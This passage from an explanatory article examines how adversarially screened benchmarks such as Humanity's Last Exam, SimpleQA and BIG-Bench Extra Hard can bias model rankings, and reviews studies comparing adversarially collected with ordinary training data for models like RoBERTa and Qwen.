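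The most doubtful comparison is between o1 and o3-mini, a newer OpenAI reasoning model that was not on the panel. On HLE's text-only questions, o3-mini scored about 13%, more than one and a half times o1's score on the full exam. On AIME, it led by only four points, 87.3% to 83.3%. Screening would exaggerate this kind of HLE lead, but the two tests measure different skills, so the contrast doesn't show how much of the lead is artificial.

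### SimpleQA: one wrong answer in four

OpenAI used a much looser screening rule to build SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question writer saw four responses from OpenAI models and could keep the question if at least one was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For most of the project, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and get some information about smaller models.

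If each of four responses had an independent 80% chance of being right, 59% of questions would pass SimpleQA's rule, which requires at least one wrong response, and about one in 600 would pass a rule that required all four to be wrong. Models in the family used for screening can therefore still score well above zero under SimpleQA's rule.

Wei and colleagues do consider whether the questions were hard only for their own models, and use Anthropic's Claude models as a check.

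| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 47.0% |

Claude's scores were also low, so the SimpleQA paper concludes that the benchmark is probably hard for leading models generally. This reasonably addresses the worry that the questions would be trivial for models not made by OpenAI. It doesn't show that the benchmark is fair, because a dataset can be hard for every model and still be a few points harder for one family.

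GPT-4o gave more correct answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet even though the questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4o, so the screening does not explain its lead on that measure. The last column reverses the order because Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions and was right more often when it did answer. Screening could have helped Claude here, because the rule required a *wrong* response and a refusal did not count. Writers were therefore selecting questions that an OpenAI model had answered confidently but falsely, which should raise the rate of false answers for GPT-4o more than for Claude. This screening is most likely to distort comparisons of how often the two families make things up.

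*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a later revision from Google, fixed other faults in the dataset. It cut the set to 1,000 questions, removed duplicates, balanced the topics and corrected bad labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the revised set with an F1 of 55.6, ahead of GPT-5. Better labels make that ranking more trustworthy in one respect, but the questions still come from a set that people screened against GPT-4 models. If GPT-5 inherited some of those models' gaps in knowledge, the screening would still lower its score.

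### BIG-Bench Extra Hard: screening whole tasks

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used what they call a "semi-adversarial" method to build BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning test with 23 tasks such as logic puzzles, spatial navigation and spotting sarcasm. They chose two of their own company's models as references, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model trained for reasoning, and revised or replaced each task until both models scored below 70% on it.

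One task shows how a reference model can affect a task's difficulty. The original version asked whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" are true. The researchers made the expressions much longer, but the reference model still got them right. From its working, they found that it was writing a line of Python code to evaluate each expression. They blocked this by replacing some of the terms with sentences, for example "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" in place of "True". They point out that if their model had not used code, they might have stopped at the long expressions, and the task would have been too easy for any model that did use code.

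Kazemi and colleagues address fairness most directly, writing that "a fair comparison of the reference and non-reference models may not be possible". They expect the problem to go away when newer versions of the reference models appear, since those versions won't have been used to screen the questions. The results from BERT and RoBERTa give some reason to doubt that, because a model closely related to the adversary can share some of its disadvantage.

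However, the scores show no obvious handicap. The main score is the harmonic mean of a model's scores on the 23 tasks, so it drops sharply if the model does very badly on any one of them.

| Model | Role | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | Outsider | 44.8% |
| Gemini reasoning model | Reference | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Relative of the references | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Outsider | 6.8% |
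| GPT-4o | Outsider | 6.0% |

The reference model came second among these five, well ahead of R1, and the related Gemini 2.0 Flash beat GPT-4o. This is consistent with the milder screening method, in which the researchers screened whole tasks rather than single questions and allowed a reference model to score up to 70% on each task. The tasks were also hard for models not used in the screening. For example, o3-mini scored above 70% on only a handful of them.

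The choice of average affects this ranking at least as much as the screening seems to. R1 trails Gemini 2.0 Flash in the table because it scored close to zero on several tasks, often after running out of tokens before it reached an answer. With a plain average over questions, R1 beats every model in the study that was not built for reasoning. On a smaller sample of 460 questions, R1 scored 37.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 27.0%.

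ZeroBench, a 2025 test by Roberts and colleagues, has 100 questions about images that were meant to be impossible for the models of the day. All 20 models in the paper scored 0%, so these questions couldn't rank models when the test appeared, but its 334 easier sub-questions could.

### Looking for bias in the results

Researchers could directly separate the effect of screening from that of difficulty by collecting two equally hard question sets from the same experts, screening only one against a panel of models, and comparing the resulting model rankings. None of these benchmarks includes such a comparison, but several studies address the problem indirectly.

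The best attempt to check for panel bias is in an appendix to *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety test of whether models can be talked into breaking Japanese medical ethics. The test used a panel of five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept a harmful request only if at least two of them refused it. Refusing was the right response, so this rule kept requests that the panel handled well. Any bias would therefore favour the panel's families, whereas in HLE it would disadvantage its own panel's families.

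They compared 15 models from those families with three outsiders: Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Safety scores run from 1 to 10.

| Group | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outsiders | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

The 15 models averaged about 1.1 points more than the outsiders, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.30; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT scored high because they are safer, not because they were used to help choose the requests. They note that Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model tested that had also been on the panel, and that it scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1 (9.06 against 9.36).

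The conclusion may be right, but the test is weak. Opus is the larger model and would be expected to win anyway. Without the Claude and GPT families, the remaining eight models average 5.96, just below the outsiders, but leaving out the two highest scorers makes a favourable bias harder to find. With only three outsiders, one unusual model can also change their average considerably. A second estimate put the gap between 0.03 and 2.11 points, which is consistent with almost no bias or a large one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and recommend screening future questions with human judges or unrelated models.

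TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has one part that was filtered against GPT-3 and one that was not. The unfiltered part is an imperfect control, because the same people wrote it after learning from the filtered part what fooled GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 model was among the least truthful on the test, which could simply be a result of filtering against it. But larger models also did worse than smaller ones in the separate GPT-J family, which was not used in the filtering. This comparison is more useful than the one between the two parts, and it shows that the pattern was not only an artifact of filtering, although the two families are similar enough to share some errors.

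Other work shows that large language models do have weaknesses specific enough for question selection to exploit. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded MMLU questions, without changing their meaning, to hurt or help a chosen model while leaving others mostly unaffected. The changes altered the models' ranking. They were deliberately seeking such effects, however, and screening questions against a panel of models from three companies is much less targeted.

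A related bias appears when a model writes the test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that models tend to favour themselves in tests they generate, and that the effect grows if they also do the grading. Leading models mostly agreed and showed little bias when they ranked three open models that had played no part in making the test, but their bias was significant when they ranked one another. The study concerns writing questions rather than screening them, but it also suggests that the order of models that stayed out of the process is more trustworthy than the order of those that took part.

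### Comparing later models

By this rule, HLE should rank models released after it better than it ranked the first ones. The *Nature* version gives scores for three later models, none of which was used to screen the questions: 25.3% ± 1.7 for GPT-5, 21.6% ± 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7.8% ± 1.1 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The questions were screened against older models from the same developers. For text-only questions, four of the six models on the panel came from OpenAI, one from Google and one from Anthropic. If screening against a developer's older models also puts its newer ones at a disadvantage, GPT-5 should be affected most, yet it came first. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore believable, and could be an underestimate. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini is also hard to attribute to the panel, since Google and Anthropic each had one model on it.

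Comparing a model with its own predecessor is less reliable. Claude's score rose from 4.1% to 7.8% between version 3.5 and version 4, but only the older model was on the screening panel, so some increase would be likely even if the two were equally capable.

Another reason the organisers list these later models separately is that their developers had access to the published questions. Even if a developer doesn't deliberately train on the questions, copies can spread across the web and into training data. The private set exists to detect this kind of overfitting.

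### From 8% to 74.2%

In the early 2025 paper, the best score on the full exam was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

Screening explains little of this rise. The 8% starting point is too low because it is the score of o1, which was on the screening panel. But the rise is still about 61 points from o3-mini's score of roughly 13%, and 49 points from GPT-5's 25.3%. Models can now answer most of a large set of expert questions that every model on the panel failed less than two years earlier.

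The rise in scores doesn't measure how much better models have become at expert questions in general, because the exam leaves out the roughly 81% of writers' attempts that failed to beat the panel. A model that could answer everything any panel member answered, plus 74.2% of the rest, would score about 95% on the full set of attempts, against 81% for the panel's members combined. This comparison is only an illustration, since many attempts were variants of one question and reviewers later rejected most of the questions that passed. The exam's whole scale covers only the last fifth of that range, so it magnifies differences between models, much as ImageNet-A magnified the gaps between image classifiers stronger than ResNet-50.

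Tool use and changes to the questions also complicate the comparison. A model with tools may be able to search the web or run code, which the panel members could not do in the original evaluation. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the organisers used search-enabled versions of GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models to help find questions that were easy to look up, then removed those questions and replaced some of them from a backup pool. A score from the first weeks of the exam and one from 2026 may therefore refer to slightly different tests.

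### Wrong answers in the key

As scores rise, mistakes in the answer key start to matter more than the choice of panel. Screening concentrates these mistakes, as it does with a single adversary, and a stronger panel concentrates them more, so it requires more careful human review. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions, 200 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and no panel member gives any of those wrong answers, so all 200 survive. If the panel solves 80% of the sound questions, 1,960 of those remain and 9% of the surviving set has a wrong key. If a stronger panel solves 95%, only 490 sound questions remain and the share with a wrong key rises to 29%.

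Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions and reported that nearly 30% of the answers were probably wrong. The exam's organisers then reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions and put the disagreement at about 18%. Experts may sometimes disagree with a correct answer, but even 15.4% is large for a test meant to separate the best models.

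If 15.4% of the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A score of 74.2% would then be about ten points below that, rather than 26 points below a perfect score. A three-point gap between two leading models amounts to 75 questions, far fewer than the roughly 385 in dispute, so it could come from ability or from which model happens to agree with the key where the key is doubtful. A score far above 85% would be suspect, because the easiest way for a model to match wrong answers is to have seen them before.

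The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. This can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, which comes from a different model on different questions. The cleaner answer key should make the ranking of the top models more meaningful, but the smaller set makes it less precise. If scores are treated as separate samples, two models scoring around 70% need to be about four points apart on 1,000 questions for the difference to be clear, compared with about two and a half on the full exam. Cleaning the key also doesn't remove the effect of screening questions against the original panel of models, although that is probably the smaller problem for models this far beyond the panel.

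### Comparing models with people

No panel of people screened the questions, so comparing models with people is the least fair comparison of all. In their 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, note that benchmark builders often pick tasks on which current models do poorly relative to people, which biases the comparison.

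In practice, the selection works against the models and also favours people. SimpleQA kept a question only if a model got it wrong and a second person independently gave the same answer as the writer. When a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the agreed ones, while GPT-4o scored 38.2% on the full set. People could also consult web pages, while the models had to rely on memory.

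Such a rule can create a large gap between equally accurate test takers. Suppose a person and a model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, with independent errors. Of the 200 questions the model misses, the person gets 160 right. On a test of only those 160 questions, the person scores 100% and the model scores zero. Selecting questions that the model gets right and the person gets wrong would also yield 160 questions, but with the opposite result.

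## Comparing training methods on adversarial and ordinary data

Researchers also train models on adversarially collected questions, hoping to fix the weaknesses that writers find. To test whether this works, they train one copy of a pretrained model on adversarial data and another on data from *standard data collection*, in which people write examples with no model in the loop. They then compare the two copies on a test set. If the test set is adversarial, this comparison may have the same flaw as a comparison between models. The copies get credit for answering questions an adversary missed but not for keeping skills the adversary already had.

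### Early gains from adversarial training data

In the first experiments, RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 31.1% on ANLI's three test sets combined, slightly below chance. When Nie and colleagues added the ANLI training data and FEVER, the score rose to 53.7%. Adding FEVER alone raised it only to 32.8%, so FEVER contributed little. RoBERTa's accuracy stayed at 92.6% on SNLI and moved from 90.8% to 91.0% on MNLI, so the adversarial data seemed to help on hard questions without lowering accuracy on ordinary ones.

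More training data often helps whatever its source, so Nie and colleagues also compared training sets of the same size. They replaced some of the SNLI and MNLI examples with the same number of ANLI examples. On ANLI's development questions, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% in the first round, from 24.8% to 42.4% in the second and from 31.1% to 40.5% in the third. Its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by no more than 0.1 points.

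They concluded that adversarial data is more efficient than normally collected data. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from ANLI's own questions. On the ordinary benchmarks the two training sets tied, which is still a respectable result for ANLI, because its examples had replaced ones written for those benchmarks. But SNLI and MNLI still supplied more than 80% of the mixture. After training on ANLI alone, RoBERTa scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI, which is 9.1 and 4.5 points lower than after training on SNLI and MNLI. (It also had less than a fifth as much data to learn from.)

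Nie and colleagues tried RoBERTa on "stress tests", older sets of NLI questions that each target one known difficulty. Adding ANLI to the training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%, but barely changed scores on negation, misspellings and misleading word overlap. About a third of the examples from ANLI's first two rounds involved numbers, so the model probably learned what the examples' writers had concentrated on.

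Some of the gain may also come from the model learning the writers' habits. ANLI's test set includes questions by writers who contributed nothing to the training data. Before ANLI training, RoBERTa scored about the same on these questions as on the whole test set (31.4% against 31.1%), but afterwards it scored four points lower on them (49.7% against 53.7%). Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. It is small compared with a gain of more than 20 points, but one would expect a difference in this direction if the model had learned some writers' styles.

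Bartolo and colleagues also varied the adversary. They trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from a single source, either SQuAD or one of the three AdversarialQA collections, and took the SQuAD questions from the same passages as the adversarial ones. The next table gives F1 scores. Natural Questions and DROP are reading tests from other projects, limited here to questions in SQuAD's format. DROP's question writers worked against BiDAF, while Natural Questions was collected without an adversary model.

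| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Collected against BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Collected against BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Collected against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

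Training on any of the adversarial sets gives higher scores than training on SQuAD on all four adversarial tests, usually by more than ten points. On the hardest test, the score rises from 22.1 to about 40 whichever adversary the training questions were written against. Questions that fooled the much weaker BiDAF were therefore nearly as useful as questions that fooled RoBERTa itself. On SQuAD, training on adversarial questions gives lower scores than training on SQuAD, and the gap grows from 2.8 to 10.7 points as the adversary gets stronger. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a stronger adversary leads writers to ask questions less like those in SQuAD.

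Part of SQuAD's lead in the first column arises because the test questions also come from SQuAD. On Natural Questions, an ordinary test independent of both datasets being compared, training on the BiDAF questions gives a score 4.1 points higher than training on SQuAD, while training on the RoBERTa questions gives a score 1.2 points lower. With BERT as the trained model, the BiDAF questions give a score 1.6 points higher than SQuAD and the RoBERTa questions 5.8 points lower. These results suggest that training data collected with a weak adversary works at least as well as ordinary data on an ordinary test, but that data collected with a strong adversary works less well.

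The results also depend on which model is trained. BiDAF did worse when trained on questions it had answered incorrectly than when trained on SQuAD. Its score on more questions of the same kind was 11.6 rather than 15.7, and its SQuAD score was 20.9 rather than 54.3.

Training on both kinds of data removed the loss on SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 86.3 on SQuAD after training on all of its roughly 88,000 training questions, and between 86.5 and 86.7 when Bartolo and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial ones. Its score on the hardest test rose from 26.7 to between 42.4 and 45.9. When mixed with SQuAD, the questions collected against RoBERTa became the most useful of the three collections on every adversarial test. Bartolo and colleagues think that a model trained on those questions alone may overfit to their peculiarities, and that adding many ordinary questions prevents this.

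### A randomized comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of putting a model in the loop. Different people wrote SQuAD and SNLI than wrote AdversarialQA and ANLI, and they worked years apart, for different pay and under different instructions. To remove such differences, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to a collection method in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

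The study took seven months and cost about $50,000. A total of 741 people wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third saw no model. Writers earned 75 cents for writing five questions about a passage. The two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model, so a writer who fooled it all five times earned double. Kaushik and colleagues used AdversarialQA's rule to decide whether a question had fooled the model.

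Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of 11,330 questions each from the BERT group's questions and the ordinary questions. The first set contains the questions that fooled BERT. For each passage, the second set contains the same number of questions drawn at random from all the BERT group's questions on that passage, whether or not they fooled BERT, and the third contains the same number drawn at random from the group that saw no model. They built three more sets the same way for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 questions each, and trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each of the six sets.

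They also held back test questions of each kind. The table gives RoBERTa's exact match scores on them.

| Training questions | Tested on questions that fooled BERT | Tested on a random adversarial sample | Tested on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 49.2 | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| Random adversarial sample | 48.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary | 42.9 | 67.0 | 74.4 |

Each training set does best on its own kind of question. Training on questions that fooled BERT scores 6.3 points higher than ordinary training in the first column and 6.5 points lower in the last. A developer who had only the adversarial test or only the ordinary test would choose the collection method that matched it. Writers were assigned to groups at random, so neither result can be due to one group having better writers.

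The reversal also appears on tests from outside the study. Kaushik and colleagues used the development sets of AdversarialQA and 12 datasets from the 2019 MRQA competition, which tested how well question-answering models perform on unfamiliar material. The next table shows RoBERTa's exact match scores on the three AdversarialQA sets and six of the 12 MRQA sets. NewsQA draws on news articles and BioASQ on biomedical research.

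| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random adversarial sample | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| AdversarialQA, against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| AdversarialQA, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
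| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| TextbookQA | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |

Models trained on questions that fooled BERT scored between 6.3 and 10.2 points higher on AdversarialQA than models trained on ordinary questions. The benefit extends to questions written against other models, so it doesn't come only from learning BERT's particular mistakes. Dinan and colleagues found a similar benefit on adversarial tests in 2019 for models that detect offensive language. But on the competition's datasets, models trained on ordinary questions did better on 11 of the 12, by an average of 7.3 points.

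BERT gained even less from questions that had fooled it. Ordinary training gave it higher scores on all 12 outside datasets, with a statistically significant lead on nine and a lead of more than ten points on six of those nine. On BioASQ, for example, BERT scored 23.5 after training on the questions that fooled it and 35.1 after ordinary training. Even on AdversarialQA, its adversarial training raised its scores by less than two points on two of the sets and lowered its score by five points on the set collected against BiDAF.

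The pattern was the same but weaker for the ELECTRA group's questions. When RoBERTa was trained on them, the gain on AdversarialQA was 4 to 6 points, and ordinary training gave better results on 10 of the 12 outside datasets, by smaller margins. ELECTRA itself did no better on AdversarialQA after training on questions that had fooled it than after ordinary training.

DROP is the exception among the outside datasets. RoBERTa scored 9.7 points higher on it when trained on the questions that fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary data, and 13.7 points higher when trained on the random adversarial sample. Kaushik and colleagues point out that DROP was itself built adversarially, which fits the idea that models do better on tests collected the way their training data was. But HotpotQA, another of the 12 datasets, had also been adversarially filtered, and on it training on ordinary data beat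 training on the questions that fooled BERT by 5.5 points.

DROP's subject matter may explain the gains on it better than its construction does. Many of its questions require counting or arithmetic. In samples of 100 questions, Kaushik and colleagues found that numerical reasoning was needed for 11 of those that fooled BERT, 18 in the random adversarial sample, and 7 of the ordinary questions. The gains on DROP follow the same order. RoBERTa's improvement on numerical stress tests after ANLI training also fits this explanation. If this is right, adversarial data helps most when writers happen to target a skill that the test requires. However, BERT is a counterexample, since it did no better on DROP after training on either adversarial set.

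Mixing in ordinary data worked less well here than it had for Bartolo and colleagues. RoBERTa trained on the original set, 23,100 questions from a version of Natural Questions, scored 73.5 on held-out questions from the same source. Adding the questions that fooled BERT left this score almost unchanged at 72.6, but lowered RoBERTa's scores on 10 of the 12 outside datasets, including SQuAD (from 61.9 to 58.2) and TriviaQA (from 47.5 to 38.8). Adding the same number of ordinary questions instead raised the score on eight of the 12. A mixture can therefore preserve performance on the kind of data it contains without preserving it elsewhere. Bartolo and colleagues tested their mixture on SQuAD, which made up most of their training set.

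### Why the successful questions did worse alone

Models usually performed better when trained on the random adversarial sample than on the successful questions alone. On the outside datasets other than DROP, RoBERTa scored an average of 7.3 points lower than with ordinary training when trained on the questions that fooled BERT, but only 2.6 points lower when trained on the random sample. On AdversarialQA, the two adversarial training sets produced nearly equal scores. Discarding the writers' failed attempts therefore barely improved results on adversarial tests and lowered scores elsewhere by several points. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that writing questions against a model may matter more than whether the questions fool it.

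A plausible reason is poor coverage, a fault Bowman and Dahl also find in adversarial test sets. BERT was apparently good at questions about dates and people, so writers learned to avoid them, and keeping only the questions that fooled BERT removed still more. Each development set had 1,130 questions. The number beginning with "when" was 148 in the ordinary set, 103 in the random adversarial sample and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. For "who", the numbers were 220, 182 and 159. A model trained only on questions that fooled BERT sees few examples of the kinds BERT answered well, although it still has to learn to answer them.

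The sets also differ in difficulty. The BERT model that served as the adversary gave exactly the right answer to 32.5% of the ordinary test questions, 29.6% of the random adversarial sample, and none of the questions that fooled it. By this measure, the random sample was only slightly harder than the ordinary questions.

Faulty questions are another possible cause. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about 20% of the questions, and discarded a writer's work only if at least a fifth of that writer's checked questions were faulty. Many faulty questions must have stayed in. Keeping only the questions that fool a model increases the share of faulty ones, in a training set as in a test set. One published question that fooled BERT asks both what Lothal, an ancient city, is and where it was, although the answer has to be a single stretch of text. A typical ordinary question asks only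 which company released the album *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

Kaushik and colleagues did not test these causes separately, but the ANLI results offer some evidence about them. Nie and colleagues compared equal numbers of examples that had fooled the model and examples that nobody had checked. The examples that had fooled the model were much better training data, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unchecked examples did no better than guessing. People had verified every ANLI example that counted as fooling the model, so label errors could account for part of the difference between the two studies. Nie and colleagues also scored models on adversarial questions, where a lack of easy training examples would do the least harm.

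### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues tested a single round of collection against a fixed model. Writers can repeat a trick that works on a fixed model, whereas retraining the model on their questions should force them to find new tricks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what happens when collection runs for much longer. At full scale this would take years, so they shrank the task to ten passages from out-of-copyright books and ran 20 rounds of about a day each.

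Writers composed statements about a passage, and the model judged whether the passage entailed them or not. The study merged the "contradiction" and "neutral" labels of ordinary NLI because people often disagree about which of the two applies. It compared three ways of collecting the statements:

- **No model.** Writers worked without seeing any predictions.
- **Static model.** Writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
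- **Dynamic model.** Writers began with the same RoBERTa model, but after each round Wallace and colleagues trained it further on everything this group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in total. At least three other people labelled each statement. Wallace and colleagues kept it if all three agreed or, after two more people labelled it, if four out of five agreed. This left 7,684 statements from the group with no model, 7,102 from the static group and 6,911 from the dynamic group. They then trained the starting RoBERTa model on each group's data, including both successful and failed attempts to fool the model.

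The test set was separate from the three groups and was written without a model in the loop. Three members of the research team wrote 680 statements about the ten passages, and five outside researchers who had published on NLI and misleading cues in data wrote another 320. The team removed 21 statements that too many people labeled incorrectly. People labeled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

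For the first four rounds, the data collected without a model trained the most accurate models. After that, its benefit levelled off, while the adversarial data kept improving accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the dynamic group's data reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on data collected without a model, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The static group's data produced a result in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The adversarial groups had fewer examples, so the amount of data cannot explain their lead. An adversarial example cost roughly twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues still consider it better value in the long run, because adding ordinary examples had stopped improving accuracy.

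Differences between the statements may explain this result. For a passage on Michael Faraday, a writer working with no model stated the name of Faraday's mother, while a writer in the last round of the dynamic group wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, which a reader has to work out from the text. The dynamic group's statements were longer on average (12.1 words against 10.1), had more complex grammar and resembled one another less. Their labels were also harder to predict without the passages. A model given only the statements predicted 75.4% of the labels correctly in the data collected with no model and 69.7% in the dynamic group's data.

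A dataset built around one model's errors might help only that model. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a model with a different design, on the same data. It scored 83.1% when trained on the data collected without a model, 84.6% on the static group's data and 85.8% on the dynamic group's. The order was the same as for RoBERTa, but the dynamic data reduced errors by 16% relative to the no-model data, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, so part of the benefit seems to be specific to RoBERTa.

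The benefit disappeared on questions about other passages. Wallace and colleagues tested the models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a set of questions designed to catch models that rely on shallow grammatical cues. All three final models scored about the same as the model they had started from. This is weak evidence against adversarial data in particular, because the ordinary data did not help either. Seven thousand statements about ten passages probably could not add much to a model that had already trained on around a million NLI examples.

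### Reconciling the two studies

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the number of rounds explains why their results differ from those of Kaushik and colleagues. Their first four rounds support this, since ordinary data was ahead early on in both studies. But the static group, whose adversary never changed, also finished ahead of ordinary data. Retraining the adversary therefore increased the advantage of adversarial data but wasn't necessary for it.

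The number of questions per passage may matter more. Kaushik and colleagues selected 11,330 training questions for the BERT comparison, covering 3,412 passages, or about three per passage. Wallace and colleagues collected around 700 statements per passage. People writing statements about a short text usually start with the obvious facts, which run out after a few hundred statements. A model in the loop then gives writers a reason to keep looking. With thousands of passages, writers without a model can keep producing new material by moving to the next text, so ordinary data might not level off until much later, if at all. Most real training sets are closer to this second case.

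The two studies also tested different things. Wallace and colleagues tested models on the passages used in training, while most of the outside datasets in the randomized study had unfamiliar texts and different kinds of question. The studies' main results are compatible, because adversarial data can help a model learn familiar material more thoroughly without helping it elsewhere, as the results on HANS and MNLI suggest.

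The comparison also depends on who wrote the test. In the randomized study, the same group of writers produced the ordinary training and test questions, which gives ordinary training an advantage on that test. The experts' test set avoids this problem, so it is fairer, but it may still favor adversarial data. The experts wanted it to be challenging, and because they study the shortcuts that models take, they know which statements models tend to get wrong. Wallace and colleagues also report that training on dynamic data gives better results on a pool of validation examples from all three groups. This second result adds little, because two of those groups were trying to fool a model.

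Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, which would need many rounds of collection, thousands of passages, random assignment of writers, and a test set that none of the writing groups produced. Until then, the randomized study is the better guide for a developer who plans one round of collection over a broad range of texts, and the result from Wallace and colleagues is better for one who needs a model to be reliable on a narrow set of texts.

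### Adversarial training data for large language models

Recent studies with large language models rarely ask people to write questions. More often, they select hard problems from an existing pool or have another model generate the attacks. Several report gains on ordinary tests, which makes adversarial training look better than it did in the randomized study. However, these studies also use different training methods.

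Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, divided training problems by whether the model could already solve them. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each model tried every training problem five times. They counted a problem as failed if fewer than a quarter of the model's attempts were correct, which here means at most one in five. They then trained separate copies of each model on the failed problems, on an equal number of the other problems, and on all the problems. They tested each copy on GSM8K's ordinary, unfiltered test set. The figures are accuracies for two Qwen models from Alibaba and one Phi model from Microsoft.

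| Training problems | Phi-4 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by the model | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| Same number of other problems | 78% | 68% | 71% |
| All problems | 85% | 77% | 85% |

Training on the failed problems gives scores about 15 points higher than training on an equal number of easier ones. The lead over training on all the problems, which is more relevant to a developer, is 7 points for two of the models and 1 point for the third. In a separate experiment, training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave scores 1 to 5 points higher on GSM8K than training on a random tenth.

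These gains depend on how the models learned. Pikus and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*, the difference between its own reward and the group's average:

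advantage = r − average r

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Hard problems produced a mix of correct and wrong answers for longer. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of training steps on the hardest tenth of problems had mixed results, compared with 19% on a random tenth and 4% on the easiest tenth.

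BERT and RoBERTa learned from a marked answer to every question, so they could learn even from the easy ones. GRPO also penalises a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which should help it keep skills that the hard problems do not exercise. The failed problems came from the same pool as the test, and no writer steered them towards unusual topics. The result is good evidence for choosing hard problems from a sound pool when training with GRPO, but much weaker evidence about questions that people write to defeat a model.

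Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B models on 15 problems from the 2025 AIME, a harder competition. Within eight attempts, the model trained on the hardest problems solved six (40%), only one more than the untrained model (33%).

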